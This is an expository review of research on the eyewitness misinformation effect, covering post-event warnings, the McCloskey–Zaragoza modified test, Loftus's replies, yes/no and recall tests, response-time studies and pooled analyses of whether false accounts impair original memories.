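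More generally, a successful warning need not mean that the original memory survives. Suppose the witness to the burglary remembers no tool from the slides but does remember reading about a screwdriver. The experimenter tells her that the account contained mistakes, then asks her to choose between a hammer and a screwdriver. If she distrusts the screwdriver because she read about it, she will correctly choose the hammer without remembering it from the slides.

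The table shows how large this effect can be in an invented example of 100 witnesses, 40 of whom remember the hammer after seeing the slides.

| Condition | Witnesses who remember the hammer at the test | What the others do | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 40 | 60 guess | 70 |
| Misled, no warning | 40 | 60 follow the account | 40 |
| Misled, warned | 40 | 60 ignore the account and guess | 70 |
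| Misled, warned | 40 | 60 avoid the screwdriver | 100 |
| Misled, warned, 20 memories erased | 20 | 20 avoid the screwdriver and 60 guess | 70 |

In the third row, the warning removes the whole misinformation effect although nobody has recovered a memory. In the last row, it does the same even though the account has erased half of the memories of the hammer. A return to the control level is therefore compatible with coexistence, response bias and substantial overwriting.

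An effective warning shows that many of the errors depended on how people treated the account when they answered, and that a person who reports a screwdriver may still be able to give another answer. To show that the hammer is still in memory, the experimenter needs a test that witnesses can't pass just by avoiding the screwdriver, such as naming the tool without help or choosing between the hammer and several tools nobody has mentioned. A failed warning doesn't establish overwriting either, because a warning gives the witness a reason to search her memory but no cue to help her find the hammer.

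Other research confirms that warned people avoid what they have read. Echterhoff and colleagues found that a warning made people suspicious of true and false details alike, so they rejected some that the account had reported correctly, a result known as the tainted truth effect. They also found that warned people took longer to answer questions about things the account had mentioned, and gave higher ratings for vividness and visual detail to things they had really seen. So warnings may also lead people to examine their memories more carefully.

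### How well warnings work

Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 155 estimates of the effect from 25 studies in which a warning came after the false account. On average, a warning cut the misinformation effect roughly in half, but the effect disappeared in some studies, including Christiaansen and Ochalek's, and remained strong in others. Warnings seem to work especially well when the experimenter reveals the real purpose of the study, which Blank and Launay call "enlightenment".

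They suggested that unwarned participants often misunderstand the task. The experimenter has led them to believe that the account is accurate, so they see no reason to distinguish it from what they saw in the slides. A warning corrects this misunderstanding. Like the other explanations of why warnings work, this one concerns how people use their memories. The half of the effect that remains after an average warning might come from lost or blocked memories, but it might equally come from weak warnings or from people forgetting where they came across the false detail.

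Timing offers some support for the last possibility. A warning given soon after the false account reduced errors, but it no longer helped when experimenters delayed both the warning and the final test by 24 hours. To discount the screwdriver, a witness has to remember that she read about it, and a day later she may know only that a screwdriver seems familiar. Gradual loss of the original memory would also produce this result.

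Brain scans provide a different kind of evidence. Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024), in *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, describe their group's experiment in which people watched 22 minutes of a silent burglary from the film *Rififi* and later heard a narrative with false details. The final test offered four answers, so people who avoided the false one still had three to choose from. People who had been warned chose the false answers less often. During the test, they also showed more activity in visual areas of the brain linked to the film and less in auditory areas linked to the narrative. The more strongly these visual areas responded, the less often people chose the false details. This suggests that the warning affected what people tried to retrieve, and not only which answer they gave. It does not show that they retrieved the particular detail, since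 someone trying to remember a rope tied to an umbrella in a film may activate visual areas and still fail to remember it.

### Warnings before the false account

Some people in that experiment heard the warning before the narrative, and an early warning may work for quite different reasons than a late one. In Greene's study, people warned in advance also read the narrative more slowly, which may have helped them notice the false details. Karanian and colleagues consider two mechanisms. A warned listener may take more care to store a false detail together with its source, or she may pay less attention to the whole narrative and store less of it. Either would protect her from being misled, but in the second case the false detail hardly enters memory, so her good performance doesn't show what would have happened to the original memory if it had.

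Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) reports that early warnings reduced errors even when people took repeated memory tests, as witnesses in criminal cases often do. Answering questions about an event before hearing a false account of it usually makes people more susceptible to that account.

### A warning about one event among several

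Most warning studies use a single event. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, tested warnings on people who had seen several similar events and had to remember one of them. They analysed answers from 298 Polish speakers who had watched four short videos of a group carrying out surveillance missions. The missions followed the same pattern but differed in details such as the place and the device. Participants then watched another supposed undercover agent describe the first mission, with some details right, some vague and some wrong. A wrong detail was either entirely new or true of one of the other three missions. Before the test, half of the participants read that people's reports can contain mistakes and that they should rely on their own memory of the first mission.

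The warning significantly reduced false reports only when people chose from six answers, not when they described the mission freely or answered open questions. Even then, it did so only for entirely new details. Out of two such details, unwarned people chose 0.49 on average and warned people 0.31. For details borrowed from another mission, the figures were 0.34 and 0.31. The borrowed details were harder to reject because people had seen them, though on a different occasion.

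The warning did not reliably increase correct answers on any of the tests. On the six-answer test, the data were about eight times more likely if the warning had no effect on correct answers than if it had one. This would be expected if warned people reject a suspect detail without recovering the original, since rejecting one of six answers does little to identify the right one.

The experiment was nevertheless a poor test of whether a warning restores accuracy, because the false details had barely reduced it. On the six-answer test, unwarned people averaged 1.17 of two details right when the account had been vague (the control condition), compared with 1.16 and 1.12 when it had been wrong. Smołka and Rubínová do report a misinformation effect, but they combined the vague details with those the account had repeated correctly, and the correct reminders produced most of the difference.

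## The modified test and the claim that memory is unimpaired (1985 to 1987)

In 1985 McCloskey and Zaragoza argued that nobody had shown that misleading information impairs memory, either by overwriting the original or by blocking access to it. They calculated that response bias alone could produce a large misinformation effect. When they removed the misleading option, a screwdriver, from the test, the effect almost vanished.

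### How an unchanged memory can produce the effect

McCloskey and Zaragoza's example starts from the same figures as the one about warnings. Of 100 witnesses in the control condition, 40 remember the hammer and the other 60 guess, so 70% answer correctly.

Another 100 witnesses read that the burglar took a screwdriver. Suppose the account does nothing to their memory of the slides, so that 40 of them remember the hammer, as before. Of the remaining 60, half remember reading about a screwdriver and wrongly choose it. The other 30 remember neither tool and guess, and 15 of them are right. The score is 40 plus 15, or 55%.

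Some of the 40 who remember the hammer will also remember the screwdriver, and they have to choose between what they think they saw and what the experimenter gave them to read. If 10 of them choose the screwdriver, the score falls to 45%, which is 25 points below the control condition, although the same number of people in each condition remember the hammer.

The control condition cannot correct for this, because people who don't remember the hammer also respond differently in the two conditions. Adding participants or balancing which tool people saw would not remove the bias.

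### Hammer or wrench

McCloskey and Zaragoza solved this with the modified test, in which the witness chooses between a hammer and a wrench, and the screwdriver is left out. If she never noticed the hammer, she has to guess, like anyone in the control condition who didn't notice it. If she remembers the hammer but would have deferred to the account, she picks the hammer. If the account has destroyed or blocked her memory of the hammer, she has to guess at an answer she would otherwise have known, so the misled group scores lower than the control group.

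Each row of the table compares the two tests for 100 witnesses. The first three rows follow McCloskey and Zaragoza's example, and the last adds a case in which the account erases some memories.

| What happens | Right on the standard test (hammer or screwdriver) | Right on the modified test (hammer or wrench) |
|---|---|---|
| Control: 40 remember the hammer, 60 guess | 70 | 70 |
| Misled: 40 remember the hammer, 30 others follow the account | 55 | 70 |
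| Misled: as above, but 10 of the 40 trust the account over their memory | 45 | 70 |
| Misled: 30 others follow the account, which has also erased the hammer for 10 of the 40 | 45 | 65 |

The last two rows have the same score on the standard test, so repeating that test could not distinguish trust from memory loss. The modified test does separate them, but by only five points, and much of the later argument was about whether an experiment could detect a gap of that size.

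McCloskey and Zaragoza ran six experiments in which people saw slides of a maintenance man stealing money and a calculator from an office. On the standard test, people scored 72% in the control condition and 37% in the misled condition, a larger effect than the road signs had produced. On the modified test, they scored 75% in the control condition and 72% in the misled condition, a difference small enough to be due to chance. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that misleading information had no effect on memory for the original event.

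On the standard test, the control score of 72% suggests that about 44 people in 100 remembered the original item and the rest guessed. In the misled condition, 44% would still have been right if everyone else had followed the account, but only 37% were. On this rough reckoning, at least 7 people in 100 would have remembered the item if they had read nothing about it, yet answered wrongly after reading the account. People who never noticed the item therefore cannot explain the whole effect. Either some witnesses who remembered it deferred to the account, as McCloskey and Zaragoza proposed, or some had lost the memory or could not retrieve it.

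### Who gets a second guess

McCloskey and Zaragoza objected that many of the people who got a second guess in Loftus's studies had never noticed the hammer. Similar figures illustrate this objection.

Suppose the 100 misled witnesses first choose among a hammer, a screwdriver and a wrench, and the account has changed nobody's memory. Forty remember the hammer and choose it. Thirty follow the account and choose the screwdriver. The other 30 guess, with about 10 choosing each tool. About 40 people have now chosen the screwdriver, and none of them remembers the hammer. When the experimenter then offers these 40 the hammer or the wrench, about 20 choose correctly, as expected by chance.

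This objection is strong against using second guesses as evidence for overwriting, but weaker against another inference Loftus drew from them, that few of her witnesses were hiding a good memory. If 10 of the 40 who remembered the hammer had chosen the screwdriver because they trusted the account, they would switch to the hammer on learning that the screwdriver was wrong. Fifty people would then make a second guess, and about 30 (60%) would be right. Chance performance is therefore some evidence against widespread deference, the other half of McCloskey and Zaragoza's explanation. However, an experimenter would need about 200 second guesses to have a good chance of telling 60% from 50%, and a smaller number of deferring witnesses would be even harder to detect.

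### How much forgetting the modified test could hide

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) replied in the same journal with *The Fate of Memory*. They accepted that the no-impairment hypothesis was plausible and that choosing the screwdriver on the standard test is hard to interpret. They still considered the standard test the right one for finding out whether people adopt a suggestion. Their main objection to the modified test was that it could miss small impairments, because with only two options many people guess correctly.

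If the account makes 10 people in 100 forget the hammer, and the test has two options, about five of them will still choose the hammer by guessing. The score then falls by only five percentage points, half of the real loss. With four equally attractive options, it would fall by 7.5 points. In general, if *d* people in 100 lose a memory, and a person without the memory guesses correctly with probability *g*, the score falls by *d* × (1 − *g*) points.

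McCloskey and Zaragoza's statistics give a rough idea of how much forgetting they could have missed. For the modified test they reported a *t* value of 1.4 with 443 degrees of freedom. A *t* value is a difference divided by its standard error, the typical amount by which chance would move the difference. A difference of 3 points therefore implies a standard error of about 2.1 points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the true difference might lie anywhere from 1 point in favour of the misled group to 7 points against it.

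Doubling these figures to correct for guessing gives a range from no forgetting to about 14 people in 100 forgetting. A control score of 75% suggests that about 50 in 100 remembered the original item, so the data are consistent with the misleading account making more than a quarter of them forget it. These estimates are rough because they use rounded percentages, and McCloskey and Zaragoza did not report them. The estimates also assume that people either remember an item fully or guess.

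If 10 people in 100 lost the memory, the true gap would be five points, which is well inside the range. An experiment with this standard error would miss a gap of that size about one time in three. The best single estimate from the data is that about 6 people in 100 lost the memory, which is close to the 7 in 100 whose wrong answers on the standard test must be explained by either deference or impairment. The agreement may be a coincidence, but it means that we cannot tell from the published averages alone which of these explains their answers.

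The upper limit also averages over everyone in the misled condition, including people who skimmed past the false detail. Only someone who took in the screwdriver could lose the memory of the hammer because of it. If half of the readers did, about 25 people in 100 took in both items, and a loss of 14 would be more than half of them. McCloskey and Zaragoza's data can therefore rule out a large average loss much more firmly than a substantial loss among the people who took in the false detail.

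If the account had removed every memory of the original item, the misled group would have fallen to 50%, 25 points below the control group. The observed difference of 3 points, with an upper limit of about 7, rules that out. It also rules out memory loss as the explanation for most of the 35-point effect on the standard test. Treating that effect as a measure of how many memories the account destroyed therefore greatly overestimates the loss.

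### The betting form

Loftus and colleagues also reported data from William Benzing, a student at the University of Washington, who had repeated McCloskey and Zaragoza's procedure for his honours thesis with what they call a betting form. A participant divides 100 points among several options instead of picking one. Someone fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and each of three other tools 10, while someone guessing would give 25 to each. The form makes lucky guesses count for less and separates people who know the answer from those who don't.

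With this form, Benzing found that misled participants did worse than control participants even when the misleading item was not among the options. The effect on the modified test, for which Loftus and colleagues give no figures, was small, and much smaller than the effect on the standard test with the same form. Loftus and colleagues accepted the implication that a substantial part of the standard misinformation effect comes from people who never took in the original detail and are biased toward the suggested one, but they maintained that bias did not explain everything.

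This concession brought them close to McCloskey and Zaragoza on the standard test, and only a small disagreement remained. Benzing's result is weak evidence about that disagreement, because a betting form records confidence as well as memory, and a conflicting account can shake a witness's confidence without weakening her memory. A witness who remembers a hammer and has just read about a screwdriver may suspect that she has confused something and give the hammer 50 points instead of 70, although she would still pick the hammer if she had to choose one tool. Whether reduced confidence counts as impairment depends on whether "memory" means what is stored or how readily a person can vouch for it.

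Loftus and colleagues supported their case with hypnosis experiments by Sheehan and others. They argued that pressure to please the experimenter should push hypnotised participants towards reporting the original detail, yet many still did not report it. This is evidence against the idea that participants knowingly went along with the false account. It does not bear on McCloskey and Zaragoza's simplest case, a witness who never noticed the original detail, because she has no memory of it to report.

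### Memories that match neither option

The modified test assumes that the witness either remembers a hammer or remembers nothing. Loftus and colleagues objected that she might remember a blend of the hammer and the screwdriver. Neither the hammer nor the wrench would then seem quite right to her, but she might choose a tool that combined the hammer and the screwdriver if offered one.

A test that offers two clear-cut alternatives can miss partial damage to a memory, which is a serious limitation. If the misleading account damaged a witness's memory and left her with only a metal head and a vague idea of a long thin handle, she would still pick the hammer over the wrench, because the hammer matches at least part of what she remembers. The modified test would count her answer as correct and not detect the damage.

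In a 1983 experiment by Weinberg, Wadsworth and Baron, participants saw a car at a yellow yield sign, and some then received misleading information about a stop sign. In one version of the test, participants chose between a yellow yield sign and a red one, which was close to a blend of the original and misleading signs. As in McCloskey and Zaragoza's procedure, the test left out the misleading item, but misled participants still did worse than the control group.

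McCloskey and Zaragoza thought the experimenters had chosen their items badly. Stop signs are red, so a person who remembers only reading about a stop sign will prefer the red yield sign, which is more like it. The wrong option therefore attracted people for reasons unrelated to losing a memory. Loftus and colleagues called the same choice of items "absolutely fortunate". A red yield sign combines the shape of the sign people saw with the colour of the sign they read about, as a blended memory would.

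Both descriptions of the red yield sign are accurate, and the result fits either theory. Weinberg and colleagues did not counterbalance the signs, which would have required showing half of the participants the red yield sign originally. Counterbalancing would have corrected the average scores for a general pull toward red, but it would not have shown whether the pull came from a blended memory or from participants who did not remember the sign and chose the nearest match to what they had read.

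Loftus's experiments on colour, published in 1977, avoid part of this difficulty because they did not force participants to choose between two answers. People saw slides of a car accident in which a green car drives past without stopping. Some later heard that the passing car was blue. Everyone then looked at a wheel of 30 coloured strips and picked the one that best matched the car they remembered. Those who had heard that the car was blue tended to pick blue or a bluish green. Someone who picks bluish green has not simply repeated the suggestion, and has also passed over the true green, which was on the wheel.

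The choice of a shade between green and blue suggests that both colors influenced the answer, much as the students in Loftus's 1975 experiment gave a number of demonstrators between the true one and the suggested one. McCloskey and Zaragoza proposed that such answers were deliberate compromises. A participant who remembers a green car and a statement that it was blue might choose a shade between them to fit both. Loftus and colleagues found this implausible because participants held firmly to their answers. They compared these memories with an illusion that the psychologist Anne Treisman had studied, in which people who see a red T and a green P sometimes report, with great confidence, that they saw a green T.

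A witness's confidence in a blended colour is good evidence that she is not consciously compromising, but it does not show when the blend formed. She may have two intact records, one of a green car and one of the word "blue", and combine them without noticing when she looks at the colour wheel. Loftus and colleagues granted that it may be impossible to tell whether the parts of a blend are stored together or are retrieved at the same moment and then combined. Blends therefore count against the claim that later information never affects what people remember seeing, but they leave open whether the original record has changed.

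### The rejoinder and a test of recall

McCloskey and Zaragoza published a rejoinder the same year, maintaining that the evidence gave no reason to believe that misleading information impairs memory for the original event. Most of the effect in the standard test had disappeared once the misleading item was removed from the test, so critics who still believed in impairment now had to produce positive evidence of it. Pointing out that a small effect might have gone undetected was not enough.

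Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, particularly if the test can detect only large differences. In 1987 Zaragoza, McCloskey and Jamis reported experiments with a recall test, which deals with part of this problem. Participants had to produce the original detail from a cue instead of choosing between two options. Guessing is much less likely to succeed in this kind of test, so it should detect nearly all forgetting.

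In a recall test, a misled witness can write down the misleading item, which brings back response bias. Zaragoza and her colleagues therefore asked for the original detail in a way that ruled out the misleading item as an answer. For example, if a witness saw a can of cola and then read about a can of peanuts, "peanuts" could not be the answer to a question about the brand of soft drink. Misled participants recalled the original details about as well as control participants.

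Recall is also a more sensitive test for blocking than the modified test. The modified test shows the witness a hammer, which is about the best cue she could have, and seeing it may bring back a memory she could not have found by herself. A blocked memory could therefore go undetected. An open question gives her less help, so blocking would be more likely to lower her score. The account did not lower recall scores, which was the best support so far for the claim that it does not impair memory.

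Wording the recall question to exclude the misleading item removes response bias, but it may also remove some of the conditions under which blocking would occur. In the word-pair experiments, "letter" interferes with "spoon" because "garden" is the cue for both. If a question about soft drinks brings to mind only soft drinks, the peanuts are not competing for the same cue, and a theory of blocking would predict little harm. For the witness to the burglary, however, a question about the burglar's tool is an equally good cue for the hammer and the screwdriver.

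### The colour of the traffic light

Willem Wagenaar, who had helped write the reply to McCloskey and Zaragoza, published a large experiment with Boer in 1987 that compared the overwriting, blocking and no-conflict explanations. In the no-conflict explanation, people ignore the false detail unless they never took in the original or have already forgotten it. The first step in McCloskey and Zaragoza's worked example is the same, but their example also includes witnesses who remember both details and go with the misleading account.

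Wagenaar and Boer showed 562 people a picture story about a collision between a car and a pedestrian. In one picture the car was at an intersection with a traffic light, which was red, yellow or green. A later question referred to the "traffic light", the "stop sign" or just the "intersection". Participants then chose between two pictures, one with the traffic light and one with a stop sign. Finally, the experimenters told everyone that the traffic light was correct and asked what colour it had been. Vandekerckhove, Matzke and Wagenmakers (2014) describe this procedure and reanalyse the data in *Model Comparison and the Principle of Parsimony*.

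The colour question avoids both response bias and the flaw in second guesses. The false account mentioned a stop sign and never a colour, so nobody could get the colour wrong by following it. Everyone answered the question, not only the people who had already failed. If the false account had destroyed the memory of the traffic light, people who had lost it would have to guess among three colours. If it had only suppressed the memory, learning that there had been a traffic light should let them remember the colour.

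Wagenaar and Boer wrote each account as a tree of probabilities. In the no-conflict tree, a person takes in the traffic light with probability *p*, its colour with probability *c* if she has taken in the light, and the later stop sign with probability *q*. A person who has missed the light but taken in the stop sign chooses the stop sign. A person who has taken in neither guesses between the pictures and is right half the time. The chance that a misled person gets both the picture and the colour wrong is therefore

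(1 − *p*) × *q* × 2/3 + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) × 1/2 × 2/3.

The best estimates were 0.50 for *p*, 0.57 for *c* and 0.50 for *q*, which makes this probability one quarter. With these estimates, about 75% of people who read only about an intersection would choose the right picture, compared with about 62% of those who read about a stop sign. The no-conflict account thus predicts a misinformation effect of about 12 percentage points without any impairment of memory.

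The other two trees add one probability each. In the overwriting tree, the stop sign destroys the memory of the traffic light with probability *d*, and in the blocking tree it suppresses that memory with probability *s*. Wagenaar and Boer estimated *d* at 0.00 and *s* at 0.20. They considered the fit of the no-conflict tree almost perfect and found the three accounts practically impossible to tell apart, so they adopted the simplest, the no-conflict account.

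Vandekerckhove and colleagues checked that choice with methods that balance a model's fit against its flexibility. A model can always fit the data at least as well with an extra probability as without it, so each method penalises the extra flexibility, though by different amounts. The weights in the table add up to 1 for each method, apart from rounding, and a higher weight means more support relative to the other two models.

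| Account | Estimated probability that the stop sign destroys or suppresses the memory | Akaike weight | Schwarz weight | Description-length weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | none in the model | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Overwriting | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Blocking | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

The no-conflict account scores clearly best on the Schwarz criterion, which penalizes extra parameters most heavily in a sample of this size. The other two criteria do not distinguish it from the blocking account. The overwriting account ranks last on all three because it fits best when the probability of overwriting is zero. It then fits exactly as well as the no-conflict model but is penalized for the extra parameter.

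Even a sample of 562 gave limited information about whether memories were destroyed. By Wagenaar and Boer's estimates, about 25 in 100 misled people took in both the light and the stop sign. If the stop sign had destroyed the memory of the light in one in five of them, five people would have lost it. About three of these would otherwise have known the colour, and one of the three would have guessed it anyway, so correct answers to the colour question would have fallen by about two percentage points. The picture test adds some information, since people who lost the memory would also tend to choose the stop sign there, but a modest amount of overwriting could still have gone undetected. The estimate of 0.00 fits the data best, but a range of values near it fit nearly as well.

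### What "no impairment" meant

Three different claims can be called "no impairment", and in 1987 the evidence was much stronger for some than for others. The weakest claim is that the standard test does not measure memory loss. McCloskey and Zaragoza had established this by argument alone, and their opponents largely agreed. Anyone who uses the standard test to argue that a false account erased a memory must allow for witnesses who missed the original detail and witnesses who deferred to the account.

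A stronger claim is that a false account does little harm, on average, to people's ability to recognise what they saw. The six experiments supported this claim for people who saw a few minor objects in a sequence of slides and read a single narrative about them. The experiments could not show that the harm was zero, or that it would stay small if people had more time to forget or encountered the false detail more than once.

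The strongest claim is that later information never changes an earlier memory. No recognition test could establish this, because damage in a few people, or partial damage in many, would leave the average score almost unchanged. McCloskey and Zaragoza's title refers to evidence "against memory impairment hypotheses", which was a fair judgment of the evidence their opponents had offered up to then, but their data could not support it as a universal claim.

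Loftus and colleagues proposed instead to study what people sincerely claim to remember, and when and in what form such memories arise, because it might never be possible to establish what happened to the original trace. This set aside Loftus and Loftus's 1980 claim of permanent loss without withdrawing it.

It also pointed out that the modified test does not measure whether a witness believes the misleading information. A witness may sincerely believe that she saw the burglar take a screwdriver and still choose the hammer when the only alternative is a wrench, because the hammer looks familiar. She would count as unimpaired on the test, but if a police officer asked her what the burglar took, she would say "a screwdriver".

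## Yes/no questions, response times and pooled modified tests (1989 to 1994)

Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, suspected that some misled people had passed the modified test without remembering the original item. A witness could pick the hammer over the wrench just because she was sure she had not seen a wrench. Tversky and Tuchin therefore asked about each item separately.

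### Coke, 7-Up and Sunkist

Seventy-two Stanford students watched McCloskey and Zaragoza's slides of the office theft, which showed one brand of soft drink on a desk and one magazine on a table. The narrative they read afterwards gave the wrong brand or title for one item and gave none for the other, so each student was in the misled condition for one item and the control condition for the other. The students then marked 32 statements true or false. Three of these, spread through the list, each named a different brand of soft drink. The table gives the results as if everyone had seen Coke and the false narrative had always mentioned 7-Up, but the experimenters rotated the brands and included the magazines.

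| Students who said they had seen | Control condition | Misled condition |
|---|---|---|
| Coke (the original item) | 65% | 43% |
| 7-Up (the misleading item) | not applicable | 62% |
| Sunkist (a new item) | 24% | 24% |

Misled students accepted the brand they had read about more often than the one they had seen. But they rejected a new brand, which they had neither seen nor read about, 76% of the time, as often as the control students did. In a choice between Coke and Sunkist, a student who is sure there was no Sunkist will pick Coke even if she no longer remembers it. Tversky and Tuchin thought this was why McCloskey and Zaragoza had found no difference between misled and control students.

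Their figures allow a rough check. Suppose that students who accepted only one brand would have chosen it on the modified test, and that students who accepted both or neither would have guessed. About 70% of the control students and 60% of the misled students would then have chosen Coke. That gap is much larger than the 3 points McCloskey and Zaragoza found, so knowing what one did not see cannot explain that result by itself. The gap would shrink if the 42% of misled students who rejected both Coke and Sunkist had mostly preferred Coke when they had to choose. But then many of them would still have had some memory of the Coke can and denied seeing it for another reason.

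McCloskey and Zaragoza suggested to Tversky and Tuchin that misled students could accept Coke less often than control students even if nobody had lost a memory of it. A misled student who remembers only the 7-Up from the narrative may assume there was just one can on the desk, and so deny having seen Coke. A control student who missed the can has no such belief and will sometimes accept Coke by guessing.

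Tversky and Tuchin replied that a cluttered office could easily contain two cans, and that few people would reason so elaborately during a long test. They added that students who remembered only the Coke should by the same logic reject the 7-Up, which would cancel the effect. This last argument fails, because those students accept Coke anyway and so don't offset the ones who deny it. The Sunkist figures are a better answer. A student convinced that the only can was 7-Up should reject Sunkist as well as Coke, so the misled students should have rejected Sunkist more often than the control students, but they did not.

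Tversky and Tuchin also found that 19% of the misled students accepted both Coke and 7-Up, about twice the share of control students who accepted Coke and a new brand. They took this as direct evidence that both memories can coexist. Guessing could explain much of the 19%, which weakens this evidence. About a quarter of students accepted a brand that nobody had shown or mentioned to them. If a quarter of the 62% who accepted 7-Up also accepted Coke by guessing, about 15% would have accepted both without remembering Coke.

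### Separating interference from acceptance

The psychologist Robert Belli also used yes/no questions in 1989, but he asked each person only one question about each item, either "Did you see a hammer?" or "Did you see a wrench?", and never asked about the screwdriver. Tversky and Tuchin considered his design safe from the objection that people assume there was only one item. A single question does prevent people from comparing their answers, but a witness who remembers reading about a screwdriver can still assume it was the only tool and deny seeing the hammer.

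Belli's better safeguard was to compare accuracy on the hammer and wrench questions. If the misleading account affects only people who don't remember the hammer, those who follow it will wrongly say no to the hammer and correctly say no to the wrench. The misled group should then lose as much accuracy on the hammer as it gains on the wrench. Any extra loss on the hammer must come from people who would otherwise have remembered it.

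For example, suppose that 40 of 100 witnesses remember the hammer, and that half of the other 60 say yes to whatever tool the experimenter names. In the control condition, 70 answer the hammer question correctly and 70 answer the wrench question correctly. If the account persuades 30 of the 60 that the tool was a screwdriver, and 15 of those 30 would otherwise have said yes, the hammer score falls to 55 and the wrench score rises to 85. If the account also makes 10 of the 40 forget the hammer and remember a screwdriver instead, the hammer score falls to 45 and the wrench score stays at 85. The hammer score is then 25 points below the control condition and the wrench score is 15 points above it. The difference of 10 is the number of witnesses who forgot the hammer because of the account.

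Belli called the effect on people who don't remember the original "misinformation acceptance", and the additional loss "misinformation interference". Loftus and Hoffman report that he found both. Misled people were better than control participants at rejecting the new item, but this gain was smaller than their loss on the original. He estimated that 32.6% of correct answers about the original came from a real memory of it in the control condition and 26% in the misled condition, a reduction of about a fifth. People saw each slide for five seconds, read the account about five minutes later and took the test ten minutes after that.

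Interference in this sense is broader than memory impairment, because a witness who remembers both tools but trusts the account will also deny seeing the hammer and add to the extra loss. Belli left open whether the loss came from impairment or source confusion. Loftus and Hoffman thought he was too cautious and had shown impairment of some kind. His method rules out the explanation that only people with no memory of the original are affected, if those people treat the hammer and wrench questions alike.

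### Slower answers on the modified test

In *Creating new memories that are quickly accessed and confidently held*, Loftus, Donders and colleagues (1989) measured how long people took to answer. In two experiments, 542 students watched the office theft and read about it, then took either the standard or the modified test on a computer. On the modified test, misled students were right 68% of the time in one experiment (control condition, 64%) and 64% in the other (control condition, 63%). But misled students took longer to answer in both experiments, whether they were right or wrong.

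Loftus and colleagues considered two possible reasons for the delay. A student who remembers only the screwdriver might see a hammer and a wrench on the screen, wonder where the screwdriver is and then guess. A student who remembers both tools might take longer to retrieve the hammer because they also remember the screwdriver. They compared the second case to a 1976 experiment by Lewis and Anderson, in which people learned invented facts about famous figures, such as that Napoleon came from India. The more invented facts people learned about a figure, the longer they took to recognise a true one, such as that Napoleon was an emperor, even though they still knew it.

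They concluded that the false account slowed both the students who guessed and those who remembered the item. Wrong answers on the modified test are guesses, and these were slower after the false account. Correct answers were delayed by about as much, although nearly half of them should have come from students who remembered the item. If the account had slowed only guesses, the average delay for correct answers would have been about half as long as for wrong ones.

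This argument requires the two delays to be about equal, but the only evidence for that is that the researchers found no significant difference between them. There were few answers and their timing was uneven, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. A student who remembers the hammer well might also pause because the tool she has just read about is not on the list. The delay therefore shows that the account still affects people when the test leaves out the misleading item, but not that the account has weakened their memory of the original.

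On the standard test, Loftus and colleagues timed right and wrong answers separately, which earlier studies had not done. Misled students who chose the screwdriver were among the fastest to answer and about as confident as people who correctly chose the hammer. In the first experiment, students had a second and a half before the options appeared, during which they could have weighed one memory against the other. The researchers removed this pause in the second experiment, and the errors were still quick. Most of these students were therefore probably not remembering both tools and deciding to trust the account, though Loftus and colleagues acknowledged that a few might have deliberated slowly without this showing among the many fast answers.

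### Accepted misinformation as a new memory

Loftus and Hoffman saw the speed and confidence of these errors as a reason to study misinformation acceptance for its own sake, though theorists interested in impairment had treated it as a nuisance. If a person who never noticed the hammer now remembers a screwdriver as quickly and confidently as things she saw, then a few words have created a memory of an event. Loftus and Hoffman argued that this matters whether or not there is an original memory "waiting to be kissed awake like Sleeping Beauty". In either case she would testify that she saw a screwdriver, and a surviving memory of the hammer would help the court only if somebody could recover it.

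This moves the question from what happens to the old memory to what the new one is like. Zaragoza and Koshmider objected in 1989 that a fast, confident answer need not come from a memory of seeing the detail. Someone who doesn't remember a stop sign but has read about a yield sign may say she saw a yield sign because she believes the report and wants to appear credible. Loftus and colleagues replied that speed and confidence at least indicate belief in the false detail, and asked how else anyone could tell what people believe.

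Both sides have a point, because "I know there was a screwdriver" and "I saw a screwdriver" are different beliefs, and a person can hold either with complete confidence. Tversky and Tuchin's confidence ratings don't distinguish between them either. Their misled students averaged 3.6 on a five-point scale when they wrongly accepted the misleading item and 3.0 when they correctly rejected it. To find out whether people think they saw the screwdriver, an experimenter has to ask where they came across it.

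Loftus and Hoffman also adapted a boast by the behaviourist John Watson, who had claimed he could train any healthy infant for any profession. They wrote that, given healthy memories and control over their surroundings, they could train any one of those memories to become a hammer, a stop sign or whatever they chose. The results did not justify that much confidence, because 32% to 43% of misled students in the timed experiments still chose the original item on the standard test. Loftus and Hoffman themselves thought that a nearly perfect memory resists misinformation until it has faded.

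### Forty-four modified tests together

Loftus and colleagues had warned in 1985 that the modified test might be too insensitive to detect a small memory loss. If so, pooling many experiments might reveal a loss that could not be detected in single ones. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, collected 48 comparisons of misled and control conditions from 13 articles and chapters that used the modified test. They left out four in which nearly everyone had answered correctly.

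Only 14 of the remaining 44 comparisons showed a significant loss, but on average people were right 75.8% of the time in the control condition and 71.7% in the misled condition. Accuracy was lower in the misled condition in 30 comparisons, higher in 10 and equal in four. If false accounts had no effect on the modified test, an average difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

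Corrected for lucky guesses, a drop of 4.1 points implies that about 8 people in 100 lost the memory. A control score of 75.8% suggests that about 52 in 100 had remembered the item, so roughly one in six of them had lost it or could not retrieve it. That is close to Belli's estimate of a fifth and within the range that McCloskey and Zaragoza's own data could not rule out.

The size of the loss varies widely between studies. Five of the 44 comparisons come from two studies of children by teams that included Toglia, and these average a loss of nearly 16 points. Without them, the pooled loss falls from 4.1 points to about 2.6, which is still more than chance would plausibly produce. Zaragoza's own tests of children average a loss of only about 2 points, so the participants' age cannot fully explain the larger loss in the Toglia studies. The analysis treats the 44 comparisons as independent,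 although a few laboratories produced most of them and reused their materials and procedures.

Payne and colleagues also found that the loss was larger where the control group scored higher, with a correlation of 0.54. Control scores averaged 81.1% in the comparisons with a significant loss and 73.6% in the others. This makes sense because a control group that scores near 50% has hardly any memories for the account to damage.

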